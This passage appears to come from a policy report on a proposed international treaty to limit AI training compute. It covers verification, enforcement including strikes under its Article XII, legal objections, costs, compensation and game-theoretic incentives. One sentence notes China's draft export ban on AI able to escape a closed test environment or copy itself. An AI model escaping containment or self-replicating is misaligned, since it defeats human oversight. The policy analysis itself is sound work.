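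*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods of governing AI compute. Governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records and export controls. A register of chips needs engineering work but no basic research, and so does software that locates a chip by how long its signals take to reach known servers. The software might cost less than $1 million over several years. Programs that recognise AI training from a data centre's measurements have been right 95 percent of the time when owners cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners trying to mislead them.

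By one estimate, meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, or roughly five to eight years in all. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years, but think engineers could then adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were, for a total of three to seven years. Both estimates start from the same 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American research institute, so they support each other less than they seem to. They differ mainly on whether old chips can be upgraded. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report.

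Sources disagree more sharply over whether the missing tools are essential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats on-chip meters as the foundation for any rule with a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared sites without them, since they can always cut the power. Both views are partly right. Cutting the power reliably stops training, but it also stops all permitted use of the chips. Better tools would mostly affect how much ordinary use could continue under a limit, and would do little to help find undeclared chips.

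Hardly anyone has funded the development of tools to verify AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, records $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising type of secure hardware, about the price of 130 H100s, and another $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 announcement. It suggests starting with pilot projects, then asking expert attackers such as intelligence agencies to try to break the tools, and only then manufacturing them. A government that wanted a limit in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors instead.

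### Who decides that a breach has happened?

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council formally decides whether a government has committed a violation. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and the Council can rule if the answer is unsatisfactory. The Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, was able to find Iran in breach over Russian and Chinese objections.

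The United States and China would each judge compliance through its own verification programme. If the United States accused China of cheating and China denied it, a third country such as France would have to decide whom to believe, with much less evidence of its own.

Finally, Article XII, the clause on force, would let each member act on "credible evidence" without anyone else having to agree that the evidence is credible. Governments have got such judgements badly wrong, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, relying heavily on intelligence about stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist. Secret computing projects would probably be at least as easy to misjudge, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

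### From a question to a military strike

The draft's responses become more severe, but the authority to use them does not become harder to obtain.

| Response | Who authorises it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member | Nobody |
| Extra monitoring or restrictions | Executive Council | United States or China |
| Loss of chips | Executive Council | United States or China |
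| Sanctions | Each government; the Executive Council can call for them | Nobody can stop a government's own sanctions |
| Denial of chip exports | The exporting government or the technical body | Nobody can force a government to sell |
| UN sanctions or force | Security Council | Any permanent member |
| Force under Article XII | Any member | Nobody beforehand |

Suppose Japan had good evidence of a secret training run in China. It could ask for an explanation, but it could not have any extra cameras installed without China's consent. It could lawfully stop selling China chipmaking materials. If that failed, Article XII would let it attack the data centre.

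Taking away chips is the most direct of the peaceful penalties. The Executive Council could order a country to surrender them, which requires the country's cooperation. The draft also lists remote deactivation among the possible controls, so the Council might one day disable chips from a distance, which the IAEA cannot do with reactors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says few states would be likely to accept remote deactivation, because it would give whoever controlled it enormous leverage.

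The need for consensus makes a penalty easier to impose only when the penalty is blocking sales. Under Article VI, the Executive Council must approve transfers of chipmaking equipment between members, so either the United States or China can block them. Non-parties generally cannot buy AI chips or the equipment. Losing access to these sales would hurt a country slowly, though, because it could keep training on the chips it already had.

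Time would be a problem at every step. Five days is quick for diplomacy, but a site with 10,000 H100s could pass the prohibition threshold before the accused government had acknowledged the complaint. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would take 100,000 H100s about two months, which would give other countries more time. Scher and colleagues recognise that letting countries keep their chips shortens the warning, whereas a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories. They chose to keep the chips and factories because people benefit from existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

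### What Article XII permits

Under Article XII, members may use force and sabotage, which it calls "Protective Actions", against any state or other actor, including a non-party, that is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. They can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a member should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

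A member may not use the clause to take territory, change a government or seize resources. As soon as security permits, it must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the threat has ended. In return, other members promise not to retaliate against a properly limited strike or treat it as aggression. A state that has left the agreement can still be a target.

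The trigger is looser than it first appears because, under Article II, members are to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence. That would include a company secretly training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Bombing the company's data centre would surely fail the test of proportionality, but the attacking government would be the first to apply that test.

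The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can impose penalties if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. This also requires consensus, so if the United States or China bombed a data centre in a third country, it could block any finding against itself. Any other member could face censure if those two agreed. The review would therefore restrain the countries least able to launch such an attack, but not the two strongest.

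### The UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The two main exceptions are force that the Security Council has authorised and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on self-defence. But training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that does it may not intend to harm anyone.

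Many governments accept that a state can defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A project that might produce a dangerous model in a year would not meet this test. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, arguing that Iraq would otherwise use it to build nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

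Supporters of Article XII can reply that superintelligence is different because nobody could defend against it once it existed. Some lawyers already read "imminent" to include the last chance to prevent an attack. This argument is serious if strong evidence shows that a particular training run would produce a superintelligence. The draft weakens the argument by replacing that evidence with an assumption based largely on compute. The draft also stretches self-defence to cover what might be a terrible accident.

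A compute treaty that permitted strikes could not release its members from the UN Charter's ban on force, because under Article 103 a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other agreement. The members' promise not to call a strike aggression would not bind the Security Council either.

Members could argue that they had consented in advance to strikes on their own territory. States sometimes invite foreign forces in, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's Assembly makes that decision, whereas Article XII leaves it to a single government. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the strike.

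That argument does not apply to a country that never signed. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restates an old rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Article XII would therefore give a member no legal basis for attacking a non-party, and the member would still need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea faced UN sanctions in 2006 despite having left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, so they are not a precedent for one state acting alone.

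The other examples are better evidence of what powerful states do than of what the law allows. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer program Stuxnet to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, without a new Security Council resolution. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach, though the Board had not authorised an attack. The United States joined in nine days later.

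### Would an explicit clause deter cheating?

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar treaties often do. They include it in Article XII because they think it is central to making the agreement work, and that a government is less likely to cheat if it knows exactly how others may respond. They also think a written rule can limit the use of force. Governments that feel sufficiently threatened will act whatever a treaty says, they argue, so it is better if they have already promised to publish their reasons and to leave when the threat is over.

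The argument about limits is the stronger one. A public statement of targets and aims would let other governments notice if a strike exceeded them. The claim about deterrence depends on who is cheating. A small country might well abandon a secret project if it expected an attack. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither would believe a threat by the other to bomb its data centres, because the attacker would have to expect retaliation. They are also the countries most able to build a superintelligence. Against a weaker state, they could usually ask the Security Council to authorise force, which would be lawful if no other permanent member objected.

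The clause could also encourage attacks. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry could cite it as justification, and would have less reason to fear retaliation because members had promised not to retaliate. Negotiators could keep the limits on force but drop the permission to use it. Members would promise that any force they used would comply with the Charter, stay within Article XII's restrictions and be examined by reviewers from countries that had no part in it. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they already have. This would give up some of the deterrence that Scher and colleagues want, but governments could join without agreeing that other members may attack them.

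## Who would bear the costs?

An international limit on AI training would cost little to run, and the MIRI draft would charge the treaty body's regular budget only to the United States and China. The larger losses would fall on AI companies, their investors, and people worldwide who would have used better models, and the draft mostly does not compensate them.

| Cost | Who would bear it | Could money make up for it? |
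|---|---|---|
| Lost profit and stranded investment | AI developers, chip makers and their investors | Yes, but the bill could be enormous |
| Lost benefits of better AI | Users everywhere, including in countries that never built a model | Partly |
| Loss of a lead | Above all the United States | Hardly |
| Exposure of secrets to inspectors | Companies and armed forces with large data centres | For companies, perhaps |
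| Running the treaty body | Whichever members pay contributions | It is already a cost in money |

### Companies and their investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Much of it was for AI. The figure shows how much spending a limit could disrupt, but companies would not necessarily lose that much. They could cancel unbuilt data centres and spend the money on something else, and finished ones could still earn money by running existing models.

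Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and planned to use half of them for training. Under a ban, it could use that half to answer customers' questions instead, but its competitors would do the same, and the price of computing would fall. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a limit announced well in advance would strand less equipment than a sudden one. The advance notice would also give developers time to rush through their largest runs.

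Chip makers might lose more, relative to their size. The MIRI draft restricts research into better AI chips, so customers would have less reason to replace old ones. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production. A chip factory lasts much longer than the chips it makes, so its owners' losses could continue for longer.

Some established developers could do better than their investors fear. The owner of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could keep selling it, and no competitor could lawfully train another with that much compute. The owner would also save the cost of training a successor. A start-up that had raised money to catch up could no longer carry out its plan.

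### People who would have used better models

Better AI might help find new drugs, or teach children who have no good school nearby. A poor country that has never trained a model could lose more from missing these benefits than a rich one, because it has fewer doctors and teachers to do the work instead. To limit the damage, the draft permits research for particular purposes, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided that it doesn't make general-purpose models much more capable. Much of what a limit withheld would arrive once governments lifted it, but some patients would die in the meantime.

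Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets, but they don't quantify these or the lost benefits. Economists' estimates of what AI could add to output are a starting point for working out what a pause would cost, but they differ widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs suggested that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over a decade, assuming that it could take over about a quarter of current work. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expected companies to find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of work within ten years, and put the productivity gain at no more than 0.66 percent.

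The cost of a pause is the difference between what the world would produce with better models and with the present ones. Neither figure measures this, because both include gains from existing models, which people could go on using under a limit. Both estimates are also older than today's systems. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so if better models would have raised it by 1 percent, each year without them would cost over $1 trillion. That is more than the four companies' capital spending, which suggests that users could easily lose more than shareholders. If better models would have raised output by only 0.1 percent, the cost would be about $110 billion a year.

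The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs such gains against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If people value every doubling of their income equally, the best choice is to stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is about 33 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, the best choice is to stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. The growth rate and the risk are assumptions, and even people who agree on both could disagree by decades about when to stop.

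### The lead and the secrets

The United States would give up its best chance of staying ahead. At first, a cap might preserve its lead in models, because American companies would keep the strongest existing ones and Chinese companies could not lawfully train any to match them. But the American lead in chips would lose value. A country with 1,000 H100s would need less than two weeks to train the largest model the MIRI draft allows, so a million would be of little extra use for training.

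China would lose its chance to catch up with the United States. Money cannot easily compensate either country, because both want the lead partly for their defence. Giving up the lead is a huge sacrifice for a government that expects the winner of an unrestricted race to control a superintelligence, but the lead is worth very little to one that expects nobody to control it.

Inspectors would also learn secrets that companies and armed forces spend a lot to protect. The draft requires the technical body to protect confidential information, but it lets the Director-General release details to other members or the public if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. If a release revealed a company's training methods, the company could not make them secret again. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks. Scher and colleagues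 admit that other members might find this unfair.

The damage from inspections depends partly on how well AI companies protect their secrets now. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal gangs and stop disloyal employees. If companies are still below that level, foreign intelligence services can probably steal a good deal already, and inspectors would add less to the risk than companies might claim.

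### What the treaty body would cost

The IAEA (2025), in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, proposed a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The OPCW (2025) set its budget for the year at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 inspections of industrial sites. At their planned rate, the four technology companies would spend the equivalent of both agencies' combined budgets in seven or eight hours.

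The IAEA's verification budget comes to about €245,000 for each of the roughly 700 nuclear facilities it monitors. At that rate, inspecting 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite, would cost between €2.4 billion and €7.3 billion a year. The real figure might be lower, because the MIRI draft makes owners move small clusters into fewer buildings, or higher, because it requires continuous checks, whereas nuclear inspectors visit many sites only occasionally. Even €7.3 billion is little more than 1 percent of the four companies' capital spending.

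Governments often pay even small bills late. The OPCW has 32 members in arrears, and some payments arrive too late for it to spend in the year they were due. IAEA members agreed to hold the agency's budget at its 2025 level without allowing for inflation, which cut €51 million from its plans for two years. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

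An AI inspectorate could not safely stop inspections for a month. Nuclear inspectors who return after a month can weigh the uranium again and see whether any is missing, but in that time an AI developer could train a forbidden model and send a copy abroad. The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, enough for five or six weeks. A body that monitored AI chips would probably want several times that.

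Governments would also have their own costs. Every member of the MIRI agreement would have to run a domestic agency to oversee research, keep its register of chips up to date, and consolidate its clusters, perhaps in new buildings. France would pay nothing towards the regular budget but would still have to do all this.

### Three ways to share a bill

The UN divides its costs among its members mainly by ability to pay. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, the scale starts with each country's national income, averaged over three and six years, and is reduced for countries with heavy debts or low income per person. No country pays more than 22 percent, and only the United States pays that much. For 2025 to 2027, China's share is 20.004 percent. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* sets Japan's share at 6.93 percent,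 India's at 1.106 percent and Kenya's at 0.037 percent. The IAEA and the OPCW use similar scales, and the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) adjusts the shares to the agency's own membership.

The UN charges the Security Council's permanent members more than their normal share for peacekeeping. In 2025 the American rate was 26.16 percent and the Chinese rate 23.79 percent, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. Each is about 19 percent above the country's normal share. The surcharge pays for discounts to poorer countries and is usually justified on the grounds that the permanent members have a special responsibility for peace. A compute treaty could likewise charge extra for a seat with a veto.

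The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a country that has chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, normally, for the inspectors who monitor the destruction. This rule works best when the country is rich. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. Russia struggled to pay, so other governments, including the United States, helped build its destruction plants. Syria could not pay, and the OPCW's work there still relies mainly on voluntary contributions. The OPCW expects only €247,835 in reimbursements under this rule in 2026, or 0.3 percent of its budget, because members have now destroyed the large stockpiles they declared.

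If the owners of AI chips had to pay for monitoring, the charge would be small. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a budget of $1 billion a year would cost them about $50 a chip each year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it supervises.

The Montreal Protocol uses a third method, in which richer countries pay poorer ones to comply through the Multilateral Fund, created by its members in 1990. The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense that the treaty causes. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different coolant, the Fund pays the difference in cost between converting the factory and carrying on as before. It has also paid producers to close. In 1999 it approved $150 million for China to shut down its production of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. For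 2024 to 2026, members agreed to provide $965 million.

A similar fund could pay a Kenyan university to move its chips to a monitored data centre and rent access to them, and an accountant could check the bill. It would be much harder to decide what Kenya had lost by not training a frontier model, since nobody knows whether it would have trained one.

### Splitting $1 billion

If the treaty body needed $1 billion a year, its budget would be large for an international organisation. The UN's entire regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

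The table splits the $1 billion in several ways. The split by income between the United States and China alone keeps their UN shares in proportion, so the United States pays 22 ÷ (22 + 20.004), or 52.4 percent. The compute shares, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, are the Korea Times' estimates. Abecassis and colleagues' count of H100-equivalents gives almost the same split between the two countries.

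| Method | United States ($ million) | China ($ million) | Everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, Council members only | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| UN scale, Council members only | 524 | 476 | 0 |
| AI compute, Council members only | 833 | 167 | 0 |
| UN scale, all UN members | 220 | 200 | 580 |
| AI compute, all countries | 750 | 150 | 100 |

The MIRI draft charges only Council members and lets them agree on a scale of contributions. China would presumably prefer to divide the bill by compute, on the grounds that inspectors would spend most of their time in American data centres. The United States could reply that it would pay five times as much as China for the same veto. An equal split looks easiest to defend in a two-member council, and it would cost China only $24 million more than the UN scale.

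A compute-based scale would reward a government for hiding chips, which is one objection to it, but the reward would be tiny. If the United States hid 1 percent of its compute, it would save about $1.4 million a year, and a government willing to cheat would have much stronger reasons to hide chips.

Relying on two payers is a more serious problem. If the United States stopped paying, the treaty body would lose half its budget under an equal split and five sixths under a compute-based one. Article III of the draft has no penalty for arrears, unlike the UN Charter, and the Council could not add one without the consent of the member that owed the money. Charging everyone by the UN scale would be safer. India would pay $11 million and Kenya $370,000, and both could then reasonably ask for a vote.

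### Compensation

The draft leaves chips in private hands, so governments would not have to buy them. Buying the world's frontier AI chips would cost more than $600 billion at roughly $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025. Used chips would be cheaper and some newer models more expensive, but the total would probably still be hundreds of times the treaty body's budget.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes if it needed to move chips into monitored facilities. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners. This would help a company whose chips the government seized, but probably not one that had only lost the right to train. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the government must pay for raisins it physically takes from growers.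 But in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it let the government ban the sale of objects made with eagle feathers without compensating the dealers who owned them, even though the dealers lost the most profitable use of their property. An AI company that could still run existing models on its chips would be in a similar position to the dealers. So taxpayers would pay for seized chips, while shareholders would bear most of the lost profits.

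Governments could pay companies more than the law requires, which might make them less hostile to a treaty. But investors knowingly took the risk of restrictions. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so anyone who later put money into OpenAI could have guessed that governments might one day restrict it. It would also be odd to make taxpayers cover the profits companies had hoped to earn from a product that governments had judged too dangerous to build.

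### Access instead of cash

Most countries have no AI industry to compensate, so the proposals offer them access to AI. Belfield would reward countries for joining with advanced chips, and his international agency would spread AI's benefits as well as check safeguards. The IAEA already does both for nuclear technology. For 2026 it expects €129.1 million for its technical cooperation programme, which helps members use nuclear technology in fields such as cancer treatment and farming. That is three quarters of what it plans to spend on verification, so an AI agency on this model would spend a substantial part of its budget on sharing benefits.

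The MIRI plan is vaguer. In an early stage, governments would pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for full programmes of their own. Scher and colleagues also list another benefit: members could make and own chips, under supervision, without other states acting against them. This has some value for a government that wants data centres. But the same agreement permits attacks on countries that build dangerous AI, so part of the benefit is protection from the other members.

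The proposals cover inequality between countries in less detail. Scholefield and colleagues exclude it and AI's effects on jobs from their review because the treaties they discuss do not directly address either. Access to existing models would be fairly cheap to provide, since their owners have already paid to train them. A fund could buy access for hospitals and schools in poorer countries, but it would need a long contract to prevent the owner from raising the price or cutting users off.

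### Who owes whom?

India has over a billion people and a tiny share of the world's AI compute. Under the MIRI draft, Indian companies could not train a model as large as those that American companies already sell. India's best argument is that it did not create the danger. Companies in the United States and China built the technology and earned the profits, and the limit would let them keep their existing models. There is precedent for making the responsible country pay. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that abandoned chemical weapons abroad must pay to destroy them, as Japan does for the shells its army left in China. Climate treaties also put more of the burden on the countries that did most to cause the problem.

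The United States and China could answer that the danger from AI lies in models nobody has trained yet, whereas rich countries owed something for past harm to the ozone layer because they had released most of the CFCs damaging it. A future Indian superintelligence would be as dangerous as an American one. The leading countries would also be giving up an existing industry, while India might never have built one. If the limit prevented a catastrophe, Indians would benefit as much as anyone.

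The leaders' argument is a good reason for India to accept the same limit, but a weaker reason for it to pay an equal share of the cost. The world needs inspectors largely because of chips and methods that American and Chinese companies developed, and the American and Chinese governments would control the inspectors.

The Montreal Protocol eased a similar dispute by letting developing countries delay compliance for ten years. An AI treaty could not safely do the same if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single dangerous model anywhere would threaten everyone. Poorer countries would have to receive money or access instead. If payments depended on what a country might have built, a government could announce a giant data centre in order to be paid for cancelling it. Paying only for documented compliance costs would avoid this, but would not compensate India for the industry it had hoped to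 build.

The size of that loss depends largely on where the limit is set. A training run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, which an Indian start-up or university could raise, so a ban at that level would stop projects in dozens of countries. A run at 10²⁷ FLOP would cost roughly a billion dollars at the same prices. For now, a ban at that level would affect almost only American and Chinese companies, so other countries would have much less to be compensated for.

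## Why do national analyses reach different answers?

A government that studies a training limit on its own weighs the benefits and drawbacks for its own country, and has to assume that other countries will carry on as before. The limit then usually looks like a bad choice, because the country takes on all the drawbacks while most of the danger remains. If two leading governments study the same limit together, each can expect the other to limit training too, and both may find that they gain. The separate and joint analyses can both be correct, because they rest on different assumptions about what the other country will do.

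Most existing AI rules come from the first kind of analysis. The United States, several American states and China all regulate frontier AI or the chips it depends on, but none caps training.

### American chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can change the rules without a new vote in Congress or the consent of any other government.

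BIS has often changed its export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and some AI models, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

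BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 750 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days. A Chinese company could therefore train a model that the draft would forbid without renting enough chips to trigger the rule.

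American companies may use as many chips as they can buy. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to protect national security and promote the use of American technology abroad. An official would judge it by whether it kept computing power from China, and could call it a success even if American companies trained far more dangerous models in the meantime.

Foreigners bear much of the burden. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, but American companies operating there can qualify for an exception. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the two approved categories, so their production faces immediate disruption unless they are already in the other. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign company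 can need new American permission for chips it has already installed if it starts renting them to Chinese customers. None of these countries had a vote on the rule, though their companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

Even the US legal authority for the rule is open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill that would have extended them to do so. This suggests BIS once thought Congress had to act first.

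### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report serious safety incidents to the state. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law has been in force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties, and neither law limits the size of the models a company can train.

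State legislatures pass these laws mainly to protect their own residents, and developers pay to comply. People elsewhere benefit too, because anyone can read a published safety plan. Congress could limit the states' power to pass such laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, would originally have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

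The debate over state AI laws shows how much an answer depends on what the analyst counts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that replacing these laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also measures effects on the federal budget, so an accident that a state law might have prevented would barely change the total, especially if the victims lived abroad.

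### China's rules

China already has a licensing regime and strict controls on what AI systems may produce. Enforcement in 2026 has focused on labelling AI-generated content and on rules for particular industries, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies under the country's foreign trade law. The proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (Announcement 48), was open for public comment until 15 November. Companies must already register these exports in advance while the ministries work on the final version.

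Under the draft, a company would need a licence to send the parameters or other core technology of a leading model abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would count as leading if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on one of several measures. By 20 October, four released Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold, but none appeared to have passed the compute threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

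According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban outright the export of AI that is highly successful at writing malicious code, escaping from a closed test environment or copying itself. The ban would apply only to exports, so it would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system and using it in China.

China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. Most of the burden would fall on Chinese developers, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) predicts that the draft will hamper them as their models grow. Foreign users might lose little, because the ministries plan automatic licences for open-source releases and would not restrict online access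 to models. Xinhua reported that exports for joint projects within the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help.

California's law, the FRONTIER Act and China's draft all use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. A common threshold would save negotiators some work, but the three rules attach very different consequences to exceeding it. Such domestic rules could develop into the permits for training runs that Belfield proposes. Each government could then refuse a run, but would still have little reason to do so if it expected its rivals to go ahead.

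### An illustrative example

Suppose AI development will cause expected harm of 100 worldwide, where expected harm means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two powers each bear 30 percent of the harm, and everyone else bears 40 percent. If only one power restrains its developers, the harm falls by 2 percent. If both do, it falls by 30 percent. Each power that restrains its developers loses 5 by doing so.

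A power that acts alone reduces global harm by 2. It receives 30 percent of that benefit, or 0.6, but gives up 5 to act, for a net loss of 4.4. If both powers act, harm falls by 30, and each gains 9 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 4. The table shows one power's net result when it gives up 5 to act and when it gives up a higher amount, 8.5.

| This power | The other power | Net result at a cost of 5 | Net result at a cost of 8.5 |
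|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 0.5 |
| Restrains | Does not | −4.4 | −7.9 |
| Does not | Restrains | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Does not | Does not | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 5, neither power gains by defecting from joint restraint, because it would avoid the cost but lose most of the safety benefit, ending up with 0.6 instead of 4. Above a cost of 8.4, each power does better by defecting if the other doesn't. At 8.5, for example, it would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But if both defect, they get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the powers would need penalties or some other incentive to keep the agreement going.

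Even at a cost of 5, a power has to trust the other to some extent, because it loses 4.4 if it restrains its developers and the other does not. If p is the probability that the other power restrains, the two choices are equally good when

4p − 4.4(1 − p) = 0.6p,

which makes p about 0.56. A government that thought its rival less than 56 percent likely to comply should refuse. At a cost of 8, it would need to be about 95 percent sure. This supports Wagman's argument that restraint is rational only with enough confidence in the other side, and it shows why two governments could both want a limit and still not adopt one.

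Joint restraint also saves the rest of the world 12 at no cost to it. If restraint cost each power 10, both would refuse, even though the world would gain 30 for a total cost of 20. Other countries could make restraint worthwhile for both powers by paying each a little over 1.

### When one power is less worried

The two powers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one of them expects harm of 30 instead of 100. Its own share is then 9, and joint restraint would cut that by 30 percent, or 2.7. Since restraint costs it 5, it would need a payment of at least 2.3 to join. The other power, which still expects harm of 100, could pay 2.3 and gain 1.7 overall.

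Compensation for accepting a limit could be lower tariffs or easier access to chips. It would have to continue for as long as the limit did, because a government that received it all at once could then go back to unrestricted training. Governments would also have a reason to understate their concern to get more compensation.

Its public statements suggest that the United States is less worried than China. Anews quoted Kratsios as telling the Security Council that there was no reason to pause. If so, China would have to offer the United States something in return for agreeing to restrictions that would protect both countries. Neither government has suggested such a deal. The roles could reverse under a different American president.

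### How much does acting alone achieve?

The 2 percent is probably the most important number in the example, and it depends on how soon foreign developers would catch up. Scher and colleagues put the delay from an American pause at about six months, but added that nobody knows how long it would take to go from today's frontier to superintelligence. A six-month delay would not help much if that took a decade, but it could matter a great deal if it took one year and safety researchers used the time well.

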